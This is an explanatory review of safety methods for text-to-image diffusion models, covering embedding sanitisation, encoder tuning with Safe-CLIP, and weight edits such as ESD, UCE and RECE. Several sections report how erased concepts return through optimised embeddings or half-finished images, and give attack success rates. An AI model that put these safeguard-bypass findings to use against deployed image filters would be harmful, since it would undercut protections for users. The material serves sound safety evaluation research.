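# Making text-to-image diffusion models safer through the text encoder and prompt embeddings

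## How does a text prompt steer an image model, and how is safety measured?

A text-to-image diffusion model uses neural networks to turn a written prompt into an image. It starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps until an image remains. Most safety research in this field uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of models with three main networks. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), a denoiser estimates at each step which part of the current image is noise, and a decoder expands the result to full size.

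Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned pictures from the web that includes adult material. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers' documentation for the first versions, calls the model unfit for products "without additional safety mechanisms". Many researchers have responded with weight edits, which change the denoiser's parameters so that it stops drawing a particular concept. Others leave the denoiser alone and either retrain the text encoder for safety (encoder tuning) or keep the encoder as it is and alter the vectors it produces (embedding sanitisation). Whether either of these text-side approaches can work depends on how a prompt affects the picture.

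### From prompt to embedding

Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, follows the prompt "A picture of a puppy" through Stable Diffusion v1.4 (SD v1.4). A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,408 entries; "puppy" is number 6829. It then adds a start marker before the text and repeats an end marker after it until the sequence fills 77 places. The puppy prompt takes up one place for the start marker, five for its words and 71 for end markers.

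The encoder then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token in a table and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The sums pass through a transformer, a stack of layers that mix a weighted share of other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, a process called self-attention. In this encoder, a mask limits the mixing so that each token's vector draws only on tokens before it. The output is the prompt embedding, a grid of 77 by 768 numbers with one row per token.

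The encoder is the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that matching pairs would receive similar vectors. This comparison requires a single vector for the whole caption, called the pooled embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, obtains it by taking the last layer's vector at the end marker, normalising it and projecting it into a space that texts and images share. SD v1.4 does not use the pooled embedding. According to CompVis, its denoiser receives the non-pooled output, all 77 rows. A safeguard that adjusts or checks only the pooled embedding therefore does not control the rows that determine the picture, and two prompts with similar pooled embeddings are not guaranteed to have similar rows.

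### From embedding to image

The denoiser of SD v1.4 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it again. It works on a compressed picture of 4 by 64 by 64 numbers, 48 times smaller than the final image of 512 by 512 pixels. Text enters through cross-attention layers, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, define as

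Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

with Q = W_Q · φ(z), K = W_K · τ(y) and V = W_V · τ(y).

φ(z) stands for the denoiser's current features of the noisy picture z, τ(y) for the embedding of the prompt y, and d for the length of the query and key vectors. The three W matrices are parameters of the denoiser. The queries (Q) come from the picture, and the keys (K) and values (V) come from the text. The denoiser compares the query at each location in the picture with the keys of all 77 tokens. The softmax turns the 77 similarities into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the values. For example, a patch that is becoming an ear can give a large weight to "puppy" and almost none to "of".

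In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) measured these weights in the closely related SD v1.5 and found that the start marker takes more than 0.9 of the total. The start marker holds no information about the prompt because the mask keeps it from absorbing later tokens, so all the prompt's meaning arrives through the small remaining share.

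A further mechanism amplifies the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had the denoiser estimate the noise twice at each step, once with the conditioning c and once without it, and exaggerated the difference:

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z, ∅)

In Stable Diffusion's code, the same formula is ε̂ = ε(z, ∅) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)), where s equals 1 + w and is commonly 7.5. The symbol ∅ stands for the embedding of an empty prompt, another 77 by 768 grid that the pipeline produces with the same text encoder. Tuning the encoder can therefore change both noise predictions, ε(z, c) and ε(z, ∅), unless the operator keeps the old encoder for the empty prompt.

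Two older safeguards modify this formula. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt, so each step moves the image away from what the negative prompt describes. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) keeps the ordinary guidance and adds a term that steers the image away from a text description of inappropriate content.

### Where a word's meaning ends up

Embedding sanitisation can't simply blank the row for an unsafe word, because self-attention spreads the word's meaning to other rows. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) tested the prompt "a man without glasses", for which Stable Diffusion usually draws the glasses anyway. The glasses stayed when they set only the vector for "glasses" to zero, and also when they set only the end markers to zero. Zeroing both removed the glasses, but often changed other parts of the picture as well. The end markers come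 last, so they take in information from every word before them, and Li and colleagues found them to be near-copies of one another.

Studies disagree about how much the end markers affect the image. Yi and colleagues swapped end markers between prompts in 1,000 pairs, for example giving "a blue bird" the end markers of "a brown chair". The object in the picture tended to follow the end markers, although traces of the words' own vectors remained. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports nearly the opposite. In its experiments, blocking the word vectors changed the image greatly, while blocking an equal number of end markers changed almost nothing. The results may conflict partly because a short prompt has five or six word vectors and about seventy end markers, so blocking six end markers leaves more than sixty near-copies in place. Either way, a sanitiser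 that treats only the words leaves the same meaning in the end markers.

Harmful meaning also leaks from one word to another. In *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network to score each token's contribution to harm from 0 to 1. When "nude" came before "person" in a phrase, "nude" scored 0.99 and "person", a harmless word by itself, scored 0.62.

Newer models may rely on this shared context far less. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each token's vector with an average of that token's vectors from unrelated sentences, which preserved only the word it belonged to and its position. Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models, which all use transformers as denoisers, generated images about as well from these embeddings as from full ones. This is good evidence that such denoisers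 can work without context, but weaker evidence that they ignore it when it is present. A safeguard has to handle ordinary embeddings, which still contain context.

### Where a safeguard can act

Safety methods can intervene at six points in the image generation pipeline. A prompt filter acts first. DALL·E 3, for example, uses a text classifier to reject prompts that seem to break the rules. Encoder tuning changes the text encoder, and sanitisation changes the embedding it produces. Weight edits such as ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) change the denoiser, while negative prompts and SLD change the guidance formula. Finally, an image filter checks the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's filter compares the picture's CLIP embedding with stored embeddings for 17 explicit concepts and returns a black image if any of them is too close.

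Filters return a refusal or a black square. The four interventions in between are meant to produce an image anyway, without the unsafe part. They are harder to judge because a tester has to check both what was removed and what happened to everything else.

### How researchers measure safety

Safety tests need prompts that provoke unsafe images. The standard set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a manually curated collection in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. These prompts were not written to defeat a particular defence, so they don't measure how well a model resists a determined user. Researchers test that by adding adversarial prompts, which an attack method has tuned to bypass safeguards.

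Software then classifies the images as safe or unsafe. NudeNet detects only nudity, and its counts depend on the confidence threshold. Qiu and colleagues set theirs to zero, which counts every detection, however uncertain. Q16 detects other kinds of inappropriate image, such as violence and hate, but is less reliable than NudeNet. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for safety methods, dropped Q16 as unreliable and paired NudeNet with a newer classifier, LLaVA-Guard. Measured against the majority verdict of three human annotators on 250 images, this pair flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones overall and 17% of the violent ones. With errors this large, a difference of two or three percentage points between defences is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

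Two figures summarise the detections. One is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of unsafe or adversarial prompts that still yield an unsafe image, so lower is better. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used, because the rate can vary widely between attacks on the same model. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested one protected model against four attacks. Three that search for text had success rates of 3.52%, 5.63% and 21.13%, while one that optimises an embedding directly reached 39.44%.

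The erasure rate measures how much a protection method reduces unsafe detections. If the original model's images contain N unsafe detections and the protected model's contain N̂, the rate is 1 − N̂/N, and higher is better. A high rate can still leave many detections. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, SD v1.4 produced 674 sexual detections on I2P, and an erasure rate of 90.21% still left about 66. The rate is negative when the protected model produces more unsafe detections than the original. It cannot be converted into an ASR because it counts detections, and one image may contain several.

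A model that drew nothing but grey fog would do splendidly on both. Hence a second group of measures, which use benign prompts, usually captions from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with descriptions. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

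The subscript r marks the real images and g the generated ones; Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Because FID compares whole sets of images, it does not measure whether each image matches its prompt. FID also depends on the test set-up. Unprotected SD v1.4 scores 16.70 in Zhang and colleagues' tests with 10,000 generated images, and 25.15 in Qiu and colleagues' tests with 5,000, so readers can compare FIDs within a paper but rarely between papers.

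CLIPScore checks whether the image fits its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's pooled embedding of the prompt and its embedding of the image:

CLIPScore(I, T) = f(I) · f(T) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖f(T)‖)

A higher CLIP score is better. Some papers multiply the score by 100, which is why SD v1.4 is listed at 0.311 in one place and 31.31 in another. CLIP is largely insensitive to word order, as Spingarn and colleagues note, citing earlier work, so the score can barely distinguish a white box on a black box from a black box on a white one.

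TIFA checks such details by turning the prompt into questions about the objects, counts, colours and relations it names. A second model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. The score doesn't reflect anything the questions leave out, including how good the image looks, and it is affected by the second model's mistakes.

### Why a model from 2022 remains the test bench

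SD v1.4 came out in August 2022, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still report their main results on it or on the nearly identical v1.5, mainly to allow comparison between methods. Qiu and colleagues chose v1.4 because earlier work had used it, and most of the older methods that a new one would be compared with were built for it. Alam and colleagues tested every method on v1.5 so that differences in architecture or tokeniser would not affect the results, then repeated part of the work on newer models.

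The model also suits this research. Its weights are public, and CompVis lists the safe deployment of potentially harmful models among the intended research uses. Because of its training data, it can generate plenty of unsafe content for researchers to try to suppress. Its denoiser has 860 million parameters, against 2.6 billion in the later Stable Diffusion XL, which is small enough for a university group to experiment with. Qiu and colleagues trained their sanitiser in about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. The model also has only one text encoder, with a single output to protect. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders and feeds its denoiser pooled embeddings as well. FLUX.2 Klein takes its embeddings from Qwen3, a large language model, so it has no CLIP encoder to replace with a retrained one.

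## How does changing the prompt's embedding differ from editing the denoiser?

A safeguard can change either the token vectors that reach the cross-attention layers or the key and value matrices that multiply them. For some methods, the two changes are mathematically the same. The main weight-editing methods date from 2023 and 2024, and newer papers still use them as baselines. For example, *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares encoder tuning with two of them, MACE and RECE.

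### Fine-tuning the denoiser: ESD

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, wanted a model that would produce an image x less often the more it resembled an unwanted concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here P_old(c | x) is the original model's probability that x shows c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. A denoiser works with noise predictions and not with probabilities, but the two are closely related, and Bayes' rule turns the formula into a target for the new noise prediction:

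target = ε_old(z, ∅) − η · [ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z, ∅)]

ESD in effect trains a negative prompt into the denoiser's weights. It minimises the average of ‖ε_new(z, c) − target‖², where z is the noisy latent, c is the concept's name, and the target is ε_old(z, ∅) − η[ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z, ∅)]. The first term is the original denoiser's prediction for an empty prompt, which pulls the picture towards whatever the model draws without instructions. The bracket is the difference that the concept's name makes to the original prediction, which classifier-free guidance amplifies. ESD subtracts this difference, so the name now pushes the picture away from the concept. With η = 1, this push is as strong as the original push towards it.

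The method needs no photographs. The denoiser being trained generates partly denoised images of the concept c, a frozen copy of the original computes the target, and 1,000 small updates train the denoiser to match it. But the loss covers only c, so nothing in it protects other concepts. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "French horn", a classifier recognised the instrument in 0.4% of the images meant to show it, down from 99.6%. The classifier's accuracy on nine other objects also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%. A higher η makes this side effect worse. For nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the drop in object accuracy from 7% to 34%.

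The effect of editing the denoiser also depends on which parameters are tuned. ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u tunes everything else in the denoiser. ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and left other painters' styles largely intact. ESD-u also removed parts of his style from other painters' pictures. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in images whose prompts never mention it.

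### Solving for new weights: UCE, RECE and MACE

ESD takes about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a calculation. Their method, UCE, changes only the key and value matrices. The operator lists concepts to erase (the set E), gives each a harmless replacement, and lists concepts to preserve (the set P). For each matrix, UCE finds the W that minimises

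Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ\*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

where cᵢ is the embedding of a concept to erase, cᵢ\* that of its replacement and cⱼ that of a concept to preserve. The first sum is small when an erased concept produces the keys and values that its replacement used to produce, so that an artist's name acts like "art" and "nudity" acts like an empty prompt. The second sum is small when preserved concepts keep their old keys and values. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which takes about a second to compute. UCE could erase 100 artists at once with little damage to ordinary images, but at 500 the FID rose to 72.40, from 14.49 for the unedited model.

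Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, showed that a model edited with UCE can still generate the erased concept. They computed the embedding that came closest to reproducing the original keys and values for "nudity" inside the edited model, and the model drew nudity again from it. Their method, RECE, erases this embedding too and then looks for another, for three rounds. A penalty keeps the new embeddings small, because erasing large ones spoiled unrelated images. RECE takes 3.4 seconds and changes 2.23% of the denoiser's parameters, the same share as UCE, compared with 94.65% for the version of ESD they tested.

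*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the leakage of meaning between words. When the vector for "puppy" was replaced with that of the last end marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. MACE therefore starts with the words around the target. To erase "airplane", it solves for key and value matrices that process the other words as if they had appeared with "sky" instead. It then handles the target word by training a small low-rank correction (a LoRA, the product of two thin matrices) for each concept and each key and value matrix. The training uses eight generated images per concept and reduces the attention from the object's region to the target word. It focuses on the later denoising steps, after the layout has settled, so that erasing Bill Clinton does not affect everyone called Bill. A final least-squares step merges the corrections for up to 100 concepts.

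### When the two approaches are the same

Suppose a sanitiser multiplies every token's vector c by a fixed matrix M. A key or value matrix W then receives Mc in place of c, and because matrix multiplication is associative,

W(Mc) = (WM)c

If a sanitiser multiplies the prompt embedding c by a matrix M, replacing each key and value matrix W in the denoiser's cross-attention layers with WM gives the same keys and values, and so the same picture. This holds only if the sanitiser also processes the empty prompt used for guidance, because the edited weights would process it too. A fixed shift b can also move into the weights, because W(c + b) = Wc + Wb, but each layer then needs an extra constant term, Wb.

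The identity also requires that no nonlinear function comes between M and W. The video model Wan2.1 has one between the text encoder's output and the key and value matrices. *FADE* (2026) points out that directions in the encoder's space then have no linear counterpart in the space where the matrices operate.

Going the other way, from a weight edit to an embedding change, usually fails. According to *P+* (2023), SD v1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers: five at each of three resolutions and one at the lowest. Each has a key matrix and a value matrix, so a general edit consists of 32 separate changes. To reproduce it on the text side, one replacement vector c̃ would have to satisfy

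W_old,i · c̃ = W_new,i · c for i = 1, …, 32

According to Gong and colleagues, these matrices hold 2.23% of the denoiser's 860 million parameters, or about 19 million. Each row has 768 entries, so there are about 25,000 rows, and each row gives one equation, but c̃ has only 768 numbers to adjust. An exact solution exists only if all the layers' edits happen to agree on the same replacement vector. *P+* gives every layer its own embedding, which loosens the constraint, but each embedding would still have to fit both a key edit and a value edit.

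UCE is an exception, because its edits do agree. Gong and colleagues write its solution with the old matrix at the front:

W = W_old · M, where M = (Σ_E cᵢ\*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

UCE's version includes weighting factors and a term that keeps W close to W_old, but these do not change the form. M contains only embeddings, so it is the same for all 32 matrices. In this sense, UCE is an embedding sanitiser stored in the denoiser. An operator could restore the original weights, apply M to each embedding and get the same images.

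The same algebra explains what Gong and colleagues found. If M has an inverse, the matrices edited by UCE can still produce all the old keys and values, but from different embeddings. Each further round of RECE also multiplies the matrices by a shared matrix, because RECE fits each new embedding to all the layers at once. RECE's edits can therefore also be made by changing the prompt's embedding. This stops working if an edit treats keys and values differently. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes its RECE baseline as an edit of the values, and applying M to the embedding would change the keys too.

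MACE treats the surrounding words with an edit of the same form as UCE's, but its LoRA corrections differ from matrix to matrix, so no single M can reproduce them. ESD-x tunes each layer freely, and ESD-u changes layers that receive no text.

Some text-side methods have no equivalent in the denoiser's weights. SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) picks out suspicious tokens, changes only those, and builds part of its correction from the rest of the prompt. It also uses the changed embedding for only some of the denoising steps. A fixed matrix WM can't reproduce this because it treats every token of every prompt the same way at every step. For the same reason, fixed matrices can't reproduce the sanitiser from Qiu and colleagues, which adjusts each token according to its harm score. They generally can't reproduce encoder tuning either, because the encoder's layers are nonlinear and mix tokens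 together.

### What this means for a deployed model

A sanitiser that depends on the prompt can leave a harmless prompt unchanged. If it changes no token, the frozen denoiser receives the same input as it would without the safeguard, so the same starting noise gives the same image. Weight edits and encoder tuning process every prompt with changed parameters, so their designers can only try to keep the side effects small. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) makes its edit orthogonal to the embeddings of other concepts, which in theory leaves them untouched, but small deviations remained in its experiments. The paper attributes these deviations partly to the encoder's mixing of tokens, which makes a word's vector in a real prompt slightly different from the vector the edit was designed to preserve.

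An operator can also adjust a separate sanitiser for each request. Qiu and colleagues suggest stronger settings for users with many violations. To do the same with edited weights, the operator would have to keep several versions of the denoiser, or at least of the matrices that changed.

But a sanitiser that is easy to adjust is also easy to remove, because anyone who downloads the model can delete it from the code. Qiu and colleagues designed theirs for closed services, where users send in prompts but have no access to the model itself. Gandikota and colleagues' main argument for ESD is that it avoids this problem by changing the model's parameters, so they consider the edited model "safe to distribute".

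That claim is too strong for SD v1.4, because anyone can still download its original denoiser. It is more convincing for a new model whose developer releases only the edited version. Even then, encoder tuning is easier to undo if the model uses a public encoder such as CLIP, because a user could put the original encoder back. The denoiser was trained with that encoder, so the two would work together without further training.

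### The case for acting on the text

Qiu and colleagues argue that the text is probably the main source of unsafe images, since these models are built to draw what the prompt describes. If the unsafe meaning never reaches the denoiser, it has no instruction to draw that meaning. They add that synonyms such as "nude" and "naked" lie close together in embedding space, so a sanitiser trained on one word should also work on the other. They argue that edits to the denoiser tend to suppress the targeted words but miss related ones.

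Key and value matrices are linear, so words with similar embeddings get similar keys and values, and an edit aimed at one word also affects the other. Synonyms therefore distinguish the two approaches less than they seem to. UCE shows this most clearly because its edit is equivalent to a change of the embedding. If trained sanitisers do handle synonyms better, the more likely reasons are that they are nonlinear and train on many varied prompts.

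In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) give a different reason for tuning the text encoder instead of the denoiser. They argue that because the denoiser produces every image, it is hard to change its output for unsafe prompts without affecting its output for safe ones. They therefore tune the encoder to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts while barely changing those of safe prompts. This approach is sensible, but freezing the denoiser does not by itself protect image quality. When Zhang and colleagues applied ESD's loss to the text encoder, the FID on harmless prompts rose from 16.70 to 59.10.

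Zhang and colleagues argue for tuning the text encoder largely on practical grounds. It has fewer parameters than the denoiser, so training converges faster, and other models that use the same encoder can adopt the tuned version. They also cite earlier research that found that the components with the most causal influence on the image are in the text encoder.

### The case against

Changing the prompt's embedding leaves the denoiser itself unchanged, so it can still generate everything it could before. Text-side protection therefore depends on the embedding being the only input that can steer the model toward unwanted content, which is often not the case. Many Stable Diffusion tools let users start from a picture, either to fill in a missing region or to finish a rough version, and the denoiser bases its output partly on what is already there. Gandikota and colleagues illustrated this with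 two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the word was present, but the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, contributed in both cases.

Editing the denoiser's weights would have a clear advantage over changing the prompt's embedding if it removed the model's ability to draw a concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They distinguish between avoidance, where the prompt no longer leads to the concept but the model can still draw it, and destruction, where the model can no longer draw it. They erased ten objects and three art styles from SD v1.4 with seven methods, all of which edit the denoiser, and then tried to bring the concepts back.

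| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised embedding | Half-finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The figures are the percentages of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. In the last column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest; the unedited model scored 78.0% on this test. UCE, ESD-x and RECE mostly avoid the concept rather than remove it, which fits the algebra for UCE and RECE. ESD-u, which changes layers that don't take the text as input, removed more, but the concept was still recognisable in over a third of the pictures it finished.

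Gradient ascent, which trains the denoiser directly to make the concept less likely, came closest to destroying the model's ability to draw it. It also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52.2% of its images, against 75.0% for UCE. So the objection that the ability remains applies to the popular weight edits as well as to text-side methods, though not equally. A text-side safeguard can change only what the prompt contributes to the finished picture. UCE has the same limit, because applying M to the embeddings would give the same images. ESD-u also changes the layers that respond to the starting picture. This difference matters little for a service that accepts only text, but a good deal for one that lets users upload images to edit.

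## How does Safe-CLIP teach a text encoder to ignore unsafe content?

One way to tune a text encoder for safety is to train it to give an unsafe prompt the embedding of a harmless one. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, did this with both halves of CLIP, the text encoder and the image encoder. They state the goal for the text encoder as a condition:

T(t\*) ≈ T(clean(t\*)) ≈ T₀(clean(t\*))

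Here t\* is an unsafe sentence, clean(t\*) is the same sentence without its unsafe content, T₀ is the original encoder and T is the tuned one. The sign ≈ means that two embeddings are very similar. The left half of the condition makes the tuned encoder ignore the unsafe content. The right half keeps the cleaned sentence where the original encoder put it. For example, the tuned encoder should place "a vase of flowers next to a handgun" where CLIP originally placed "a vase of flowers". An encoder that meets this condition can replace the original without retraining the denoiser.

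### The training data

Because no existing function can reliably clean any given sentence, Poppi and colleagues approximated one with examples. Their dataset, ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe), contains 165,000 quadruplets, each with a safe caption, its photograph, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. The safe captions and photographs come from COCO. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to rewrite each safe caption to include one of twenty kinds of unsafe content, such as violence, nudity, drug use or theft, and then used an image generator to illustrate the result. In training, the safe caption serves as the cleaned version of the unsafe one.

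Poppi and colleagues asked 20 people to check 1,000 quadruplets. The participants rated 89.6% of the unsafe captions and 73.2% of the unsafe images as actually unsafe. They found the safe and unsafe captions consistent in meaning in 82.8% of cases, so in roughly one pair in six, training moves the unsafe caption towards a safe caption that describes a different scene.

### The four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. Two of them redirect unsafe captions and images, and two keep safe ones in place. The simpler redirection loss uses cosine similarity:

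L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [cos(T(tᵢ\*), T₀(tᵢ)) + cos(V(vᵢ\*), V₀(vᵢ))]

N is the number of quadruplets in a batch (128), t and v are the safe caption and photograph, t\* and v\* are the unsafe caption and image, and V and V₀ are the tuned and original image encoders. The loss pulls each unsafe caption towards the original embedding of its safe caption, and each unsafe image towards the original embedding of its safe photograph.

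The other redirection loss is contrastive and links text with images. It pulls an unsafe caption towards the safe photograph from its own quadruplet and pushes it away from the other 127 photographs in the batch. It does the same for unsafe images, using safe captions as the targets. One side of every comparison comes from a frozen copy of the original CLIP, so the targets stay fixed during training.

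These two losses alone would damage safe inputs as well, because the same parameters process both kinds. The cosine preservation loss therefore ties each safe caption and photograph to its old position:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [cos(T(tᵢ), T₀(tᵢ)) + cos(V(vᵢ), V₀(vᵢ))]

A contrastive preservation loss repeats CLIP's original training task on the safe pairs, so that each caption still matches its own photograph better than the others.

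Poppi and colleagues trained low-rank corrections (LoRA) for both encoders and merged them into the weights. They consider this safer than an image filter or a guidance term because nobody can switch it off by editing the code that runs the model. However, anyone with the model's files can still restore the public CLIP encoder.

### What the losses achieve

The main test of the encoders was retrieval: given a caption, which image in a collection has the closest embedding? For unsafe captions, the collection contained both safe and unsafe images, and only the safe photograph from the same quadruplet counted as correct. The conference version of the paper, Poppi (2024), gives these percentages of correct first results:

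| Encoder | Safe caption to photograph | Safe photograph to caption | Unsafe caption to safe photograph | Unsafe image to safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 36.8 | 39.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Preservation losses only | 49.9 | 48.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Contrastive losses only | 41.9 | 41.5 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| All four (Safe-CLIP) | 45.9 | 45.3 | 8.0 | 19.1 |

Safe-CLIP beats the original CLIP even on safe captions, but only because it was trained on COCO captions like those in the test. The encoder trained on the same kind of captions with only the preservation losses scored four points higher than Safe-CLIP, so redirection lowered the score by that amount.

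The two cosine losses recover about four points on safe captions and help with unsafe images. They make no real difference for unsafe captions (8.2% without them, 8.0% with them). The ablation removes both losses at once, so it can't separate the effect of redirecting from that of preserving. It also measures retrieval, not image generation, so it doesn't show which losses matter most for Stable Diffusion.

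A wrong answer in this test may be another harmless photograph, so the low score of 8.0% does not mean that the remaining results were unsafe. Poppi and colleagues counted unsafe results directly in a further test. They also used it to examine training CLIP on clean data from the start instead of tuning it afterwards.

### Would cleaner training data be enough?

Poppi and colleagues compared Safe-CLIP with the original CLIP and with a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a web dataset whose makers had filtered out unsafe material. They mixed 1,000 unsafe images from the data used for the NudeNet classifier with 10,000 random web images, then searched the mixture with unsafe captions. The first result was unsafe in 57.1% of searches with the original CLIP, 55.6% with the DataComp model and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. When the unsafe images were photographs of harm, discrimination and similar subjects,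 the rates were 47.8%, 64.0% and 16.7%, respectively.

The exact rates are less certain than the ranking. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) followed the same procedure in *SafeR-CLIP*, using an encoder they had retrained themselves. On the NudeNet images, they measured rates of 99.6% for the original, 89.5% for DataComp and 43.1% for Safe-CLIP. Compared with the earlier results, filtering helped somewhat more and Safe-CLIP was much less safe.

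Both results suggest that DataComp's filtering is not enough, but they don't show that truly clean data would fail, because filters miss some unsafe content at this scale. The DataComp model is also better at retrieval in general, which probably helps it find unsafe images too. It found the right photograph for 46.7% of safe captions, against 36.8% for the original CLIP. Poppi and colleagues still advise against removing all unsafe content from the training data, since their method works only if the encoder has already learned the content it needs to redirect.

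### Results with Stable Diffusion

Poppi and colleagues then put the tuned text encoder into SD v1.4 and generated five images for each prompt in I2P and each unsafe caption in ViSU's test set. They combined the results of NudeNet and Q16 to identify unsafe images. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images for the unprotected model and for four older safeguards, each with and without Safe-CLIP.

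| Other safeguard | I2P | I2P with Safe-CLIP | ViSU | ViSU with Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 3.6 |
| Negative prompt | 24.4 | 18.9 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| SLD-Weak | 25.6 | 19.8 | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| SLD-Medium | 17.7 | 17.5 | 10.8 | 2.8 |
| SLD-Strong | 13.5 | 13.0 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

Without any other safeguard, Safe-CLIP removed 86% of the unsafe images on ViSU but only 38% on I2P. The ViSU test captions were not in the training data, but the same language model wrote both sets in the same style, covering the same twenty kinds of content. The I2P prompts come from users of image generators and are full of words such as "realistic", "detailed" and "portrait". The ViSU figure therefore measures how well the encoder learned its training task, while the I2P figure is the better guide to how it would perform with real users.

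Some of the gap may also arise because many I2P prompts seem to lead to unsafe images without containing anything openly unsafe. GPT-3.5 classed 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe captions as unsafe, but only 13.9% of I2P's prompts. That comparison favours ViSU, because GPT-3.5's ratings had also helped to train the model that wrote ViSU's captions, but a separate classifier found a difference too (80.9% against 52.8%). If a prompt has nothing to clean, clean(t\*) is the same as t\*, so under the condition at the start of this section, the encoder should leave the embedding unchanged. More varied training captions would help with unfamiliar wording, but they wouldn't solve this problem, which lies in the training goal itself. The published results don't separate the two causes.

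SLD has an advantage with such prompts because its guidance works whether or not the prompt mentions anything unsafe. On I2P, 13.5% of images were unsafe with SLD-Strong alone, compared with 22.2% with Safe-CLIP alone. Adding Safe-CLIP to SLD-Strong lowered the rate by half a percentage point, which is too little to count as an improvement given how often the detectors make mistakes. Safe-CLIP helped much more when combined with a weak safeguard.

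SLD-Strong reduces image quality more than Safe-CLIP does, though. On COCO captions, the FID was 14.7 for plain SD v1.4, 15.7 with Safe-CLIP and 19.2 with SLD-Strong. Safe-CLIP's training captions also came from COCO, so captions from the LAION-400M web collection are a fairer test. On those, the FID was 20.1, 21.9 and 28.9, respectively.

Poppi and colleagues also compared Safe-CLIP with a version of ESD that Gandikota and colleagues had trained to erase nudity. ESD left 30.1% of images unsafe across all seven I2P categories, but it wasn't designed for six of them. A fairer comparison is on sexual content alone, where the rates were 17.7% for ESD and 15.9% for Safe-CLIP, with no clear winner. Safe-CLIP's main advantage over this kind of weight edit is that one round of training covers many kinds of content.

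### A loss on one vector, a picture from 77

Safe-CLIP's losses appear to act on the pooled embedding, which the denoiser of SD v1.4 doesn't use. Poppi and colleagues don't specify which of the text encoder's outputs they compare, but two of their losses measure the similarity between captions and images, which CLIP computes from the pooled embedding. The losses that compare captions with captions use the same symbol for the encoder, so they presumably use the pooled embedding too.

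Tuning still changes the pictures, for at least two reasons. First, the pooled embedding comes from the end marker's vector, and the end markers that fill the unused places have nearly the same vector. A change to that vector is therefore likely to affect about seventy of the rows that the denoiser reads. Second, every row passes through the same layers, so new parameters that change the end marker's vector will generally change the word vectors too.

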